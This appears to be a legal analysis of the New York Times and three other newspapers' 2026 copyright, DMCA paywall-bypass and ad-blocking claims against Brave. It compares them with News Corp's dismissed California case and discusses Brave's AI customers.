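The Times tested the Search API with one of its own stories and got back 1,291 of the story's 1,295 words, or 99.7%. Novaknown, which reported the result, did not give the query or say how many other stories the Times tried. Both would affect how much the result means. Someone who searches for an exact headline is practically asking for that article, unlike a chatbot user who asks about the subject. If the Times tried only one story, whole articles are probably common in Brave's output, but if it tried 200 and chose the best result, they may be rare.

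Even a single result supports the claim about the index, because Brave must have held an almost complete copy of the story. Unless the Times pieced the text together from several responses, the result also conflicts with what Brave told the California court in 2025, that a chatbot could get at most five excerpts of 300 characters from a page.

Brave may have changed the product since then, and its newer LLM Context service could easily return a story of this length. But five of the older snippets would also be just long enough, totaling 1,300 words at the greatest length News Corp alleged. The word count alone is therefore not enough to tell which version of the service the Times tested.

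The test can't show how often paying customers receive whole Times stories or whether any AI company received this one. It also doesn't show where Brave found the text, which could have come from another website that republished it. The Times could collect at most $150,000 for one infringed story. To recover much more, it would have to prove that Brave copied many other works, most likely by obtaining Brave's index during the case and comparing it with the Times's archive.

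In the other suit's main example, Brave's AI answer feature reproduced more than 1,200 words of a Chicago Tribune article. Brave can't say that a customer was responsible for the final answer, because Brave's own product wrote it. It could still object, as Perplexity has in its own cases, that ordinary users don't ask questions designed to extract an article. A chatbot that reproduces that much text when someone demands the full article does less harm than one that does so when someone asks for the news, though in both cases the user has little reason left to open the article.

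### How many articles are at stake

The Times says it owns more than 10 million registered works, including articles from The Athletic and Wirecutter. The other newspapers list their registrations by issue: more than 9,000 issues of the Daily News, 15,000 of the Tribune and 8,500 of the Sentinel. Those issues contain more than two million articles.

Counting each article as a work, rather than each issue, could raise the damages by more than a billion dollars. If Brave had copied everything on the three newspapers' lists, the ordinary minimum of $750 a work would come to about $24 million for the issues and $1.5 billion for the articles. Arguing for the higher figure is riskier for a publisher in New York than in California because the Second Circuit held in *Bryant v. Media Right* that an album counts as one work.

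However, Brave surely didn't copy everything. A daily paper takes about 41 years to publish 15,000 issues, so some of the issues on the Tribune's list probably predate the web. Brave could have copied articles from those issues only if someone had later put them online.

### The AI companies

According to Stanciuc, both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as Brave's customers. None of them is a defendant in either case, although the Times and the Tribune are suing Perplexity separately. The newspapers' lawyers still call the customers "knowing receivers" of stolen content, and Lieberman said in a statement that "buying stolen goods secondhand doesn't make them legitimate." The lawyers describe Brave as both a burglar and a "fence", a dealer in stolen goods.

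Much of the evidence about customers comes from Brave's own marketing. Brave described the API's most common uses as "training and grounding" several of the largest language models. Grounding means giving a model retrieved text to answer from. Bot Mutiny's *New York Times, Daily News, Chicago Tribune and Orlando Sentinel Sue Brave* (2026) also quotes the second complaint on a November 2023 blog post, in which Brave wrote that Anthropic had used the Search API to train its model Claude 2 to better answer questions that require retrieved documents.

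Brave's post is much better evidence that Anthropic was a customer than the guesses of outside observers. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic trained Claude 2 on newspapers. The post, as quoted, doesn't mention news articles, and its wording suggests that Anthropic was teaching the model to use search results rather than adding a large archive to its training data. Anthropic also released the model in July 2023, only two months after the API's public launch.

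The second complaint also alleges that Brave has earned over $100 million from copying and selling articles. That is close to outside estimates of Brave's total revenue in 2025, which includes advertising and subscriptions. If the newspapers took their figure from such an estimate, it overstates what Brave earned from the API, and journalism is only part of what the API sells.

Perplexity's communications chief, Jesse Dwyer, accused the Times of "overpaying its attorneys and underpaying its journalists" and called the suit disinformation, but in the remarks quoted, he didn't point to an error in it. Spokespeople for Anthropic and xAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny.

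### Responsibility for customers and readers

News Corp sued Brave only for its own copying, but the four newspapers also want to hold Brave responsible for infringement by its customers and its browser's users. After *Cox v. Sony*, their claim of contributory infringement requires proof that Brave intended others to infringe.

The newspapers can point to Brave's marketing, which listed "train foundation models" among the uses of its AI Grounding service when the service launched in August 2025. But training may be fair use, and the API has many other customers with lawful purposes. The newspapers have a better argument about the browser, because a setting for getting around paywalls has few other uses. They would still need to show that the browser's users infringe. Reading an article isn't infringement, although the reader's device makes a copy to display it.

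For the vicarious claim, the newspapers stress that Brave profits directly, because it earns money from each API response. This ties profit to the alleged infringement more closely than in *Cox*, where an appeals court rejected vicarious liability partly because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music. Control is harder to prove, because Brave can withdraw the paywall setting from its browser but has little control over what Anthropic or Mistral does with a passage after receiving it.

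### The paywall blocker

Brave's browser has a "Paywall blocker" setting, which users have to switch on. Slashdot's *The New York Times Sues Brave Web Browser For AI Scraping* (2026), which reposts a report from The Verge, says that Brave advertises it as working on "hundreds of top publishers". According to the complaint, Brave also promotes it with the words "Bypass Paywalls".

The newspapers rely on two rules in the DMCA. The first is the ban on circumvention, which Reddit invoked against SerpApi. The second bans companies from supplying tools designed or marketed for circumvention, and it fits Brave better because the reader decides when to use the setting. Brave's use of the word "bypass" may hurt it here, since the law's definition of circumvention includes that word.

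Fair use probably wouldn't be a defense to this claim. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had published software for unlocking DVDs. The court said that the DMCA covers breaking the copy protection, not what people do with the film afterwards. Brave could therefore lose the claim over its browser even if it wins the argument over its search index.

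Brave's best defence may be that some paywalls don't meet the legal test, which protects a measure only if it "effectively controls access" to the work. A newspaper that withholds the text until a subscriber logs in has a good claim to that protection. The claim is weaker if the newspaper only covers the text with a subscription notice, because the browser simply doesn't display the notice. Judge Stein's ruling that a robots.txt file doesn't qualify may not help Brave much, since even a weak paywall does more than ask visitors to stay away. The answer could differ between the four newspapers, or even between articles on one website.

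The DMCA sets damages at $200 to $2,500 for each violation. If the judge counted each bypassed article as a violation, Brave would owe at least $200 million for a million articles. Brave would presumably argue that supplying one browser setting is one violation, or at most one for each person who downloaded it.

### The dispute over ads, from 2016 to now

The advertising claim has a history going back to January 2016, when Brendan Eich announced a browser that would remove the ads from web pages and insert others. Adweek reported Brave's promise to put "clean ads back", pass money to website owners and share some of the profit with users.

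On 7 April 2016, seventeen members of the Newspaper Association of America wrote to Brave and called its plan to use their articles to sell ads "blatantly illegal", according to Cryptonewz's *Bitcoin Browser Brave Draws Fire from Major News Publishers* (2016). The Times and The Wall Street Journal were among them. The signatories, whose letter Poynter (2016) quoted, also called the plan "indistinguishable from a plan to steal our content". The association's president, David Chavern, told Poynter that there had been no earlier negotiations and there was "not a lot to talk about".

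It was unclear at the time whether Brave had shown anyone a replacement ad, and News Corp believes Brave later abandoned the plan. The browser still blocks ads on newspapers' pages, but Brave's own ads now appear mostly in places Brave controls, such as new tabs, notifications and search results.

That change makes the newspapers' claim harder to win. Under the 2016 plan, Brave would have earned money from the space beside a Times article. An ad in a new tab earns money from somebody who may also read the Times. Under New York law, the newspapers must show that Brave gained at their expense and that it would be unfair to let it keep the gain. Their loss is easy to show because a blocked ad earns them nothing. But the reader chose to block the ad and might otherwise have installed a different ad blocker, which would have caused the same loss. The newspapers can answer that companies that make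 other ad blockers don't usually run a competing advertising business.

The newspapers' lawyers state that the unjust enrichment claim "does not depend on any copying, reproduction, or distribution" of the articles. If it did, Brave could argue that copyright law preempts it, as the Second Circuit held of another unjust enrichment claim in *Briarpatch v. Phoenix Pictures* (2004). Separating the claim from copying also means that a fair-use ruling for Brave wouldn't defeat it.

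Brave has another possible defence in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies that supply software for filtering out material that users find objectionable. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply this protection to a security company accused of blocking a competitor's programs in order to harm it. The newspapers could make a similar accusation against Brave, although the decision doesn't bind a New York judge. The newspapers also waited a long time to bring the claim. New York's time limit is three or six years, depending on the remedy, so Brave can probably keep whatever it earned in its early years.

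### Brave's response and the state of the cases

Brave did not immediately respond to the news organisations that asked about the suits, and it had not answered in court when Rijo wrote on 3 November. Novaknown set out a defence for Brave, but based it on statements Brave made in 2023 and on its dispute with News Corp. In that dispute, Reuters reported, Brave argued that copying pages into an index is something "all search engine operators must do to exist". That argument applies to the index and perhaps to the API, but Brave will need different arguments about paywalls and ads.

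Both suits were still pending on 4 December, according to Katz. A defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to respond after being formally served with the complaint, or 60 if it waives formal service. Brave could ask the court to move the cases to California, but Perplexity, another San Francisco company, tried this against Dow Jones and failed.

Brave avoided New York in the News Corp dispute by suing first. It did not sue the Times first, although the newspaper's spokesman, Graham James, said Brave had "ignored repeated requests" to stop. The location matters because a New York judge must follow *Authors Guild* and *TVEyes* but not *Perfect 10*, Brave's best precedent on search engines.

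### Comparison with News Corp's counterclaims

| | News Corp, July 2026 | The four newspapers, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Oakland, California | Manhattan, New York |
| Copying into the index | Yes | Yes |
| Text sold through the API | Yes | Yes |
| Answers shown to the public | No | Yes, through Ask Brave |
| Infringement by customers and users | No | Yes |
| Paywall setting in the browser | No | Yes |
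| Blocked ads | Background only | Yes |
| Longest text with a stated length | About 215 words | 1,291 words |
| Status in early December 2026 | Dismissed with prejudice | Pending |

News Corp's measured examples dated from before March 2025, when Brave apparently dropped News Corp's websites from its search results. The Times seems to have stayed in the index, since News Corp alleged in July 2026 that the API was still returning text from Times articles. The newspapers can therefore seek damages for a later period, in which Brave was selling more text to more customers. Their example from Brave's AI answers is probably newer than any of News Corp's measured excerpts, because Brave launched Ask Brave only in the autumn of 2025. Some of their other material is older, such as their figure of more than 30 billion pages for the index, which Brave had put at 40 billion by February 2026.

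The Times may also find it easier than News Corp to prove wilful infringement. Brave apparently stopped indexing News Corp's websites within weeks of receiving a single letter. If Brave went on copying the Times after several requests to stop, a jury could conclude that it knew the risk. Brave would reply that it sincerely believed its copying was fair use.

The dismissal of the News Corp case doesn't prevent the four newspapers from making any of these claims. The caption of News Corp's July filing lists only Brave and the News Corp companies as parties, and the Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) that a judgment generally can't bind people who took no part in the case. A court can sometimes stop a party from reopening a question that party lost in an earlier case, even against a new opponent. But a court must have decided the question, and Judge Tigar had decided nothing about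 fair use.
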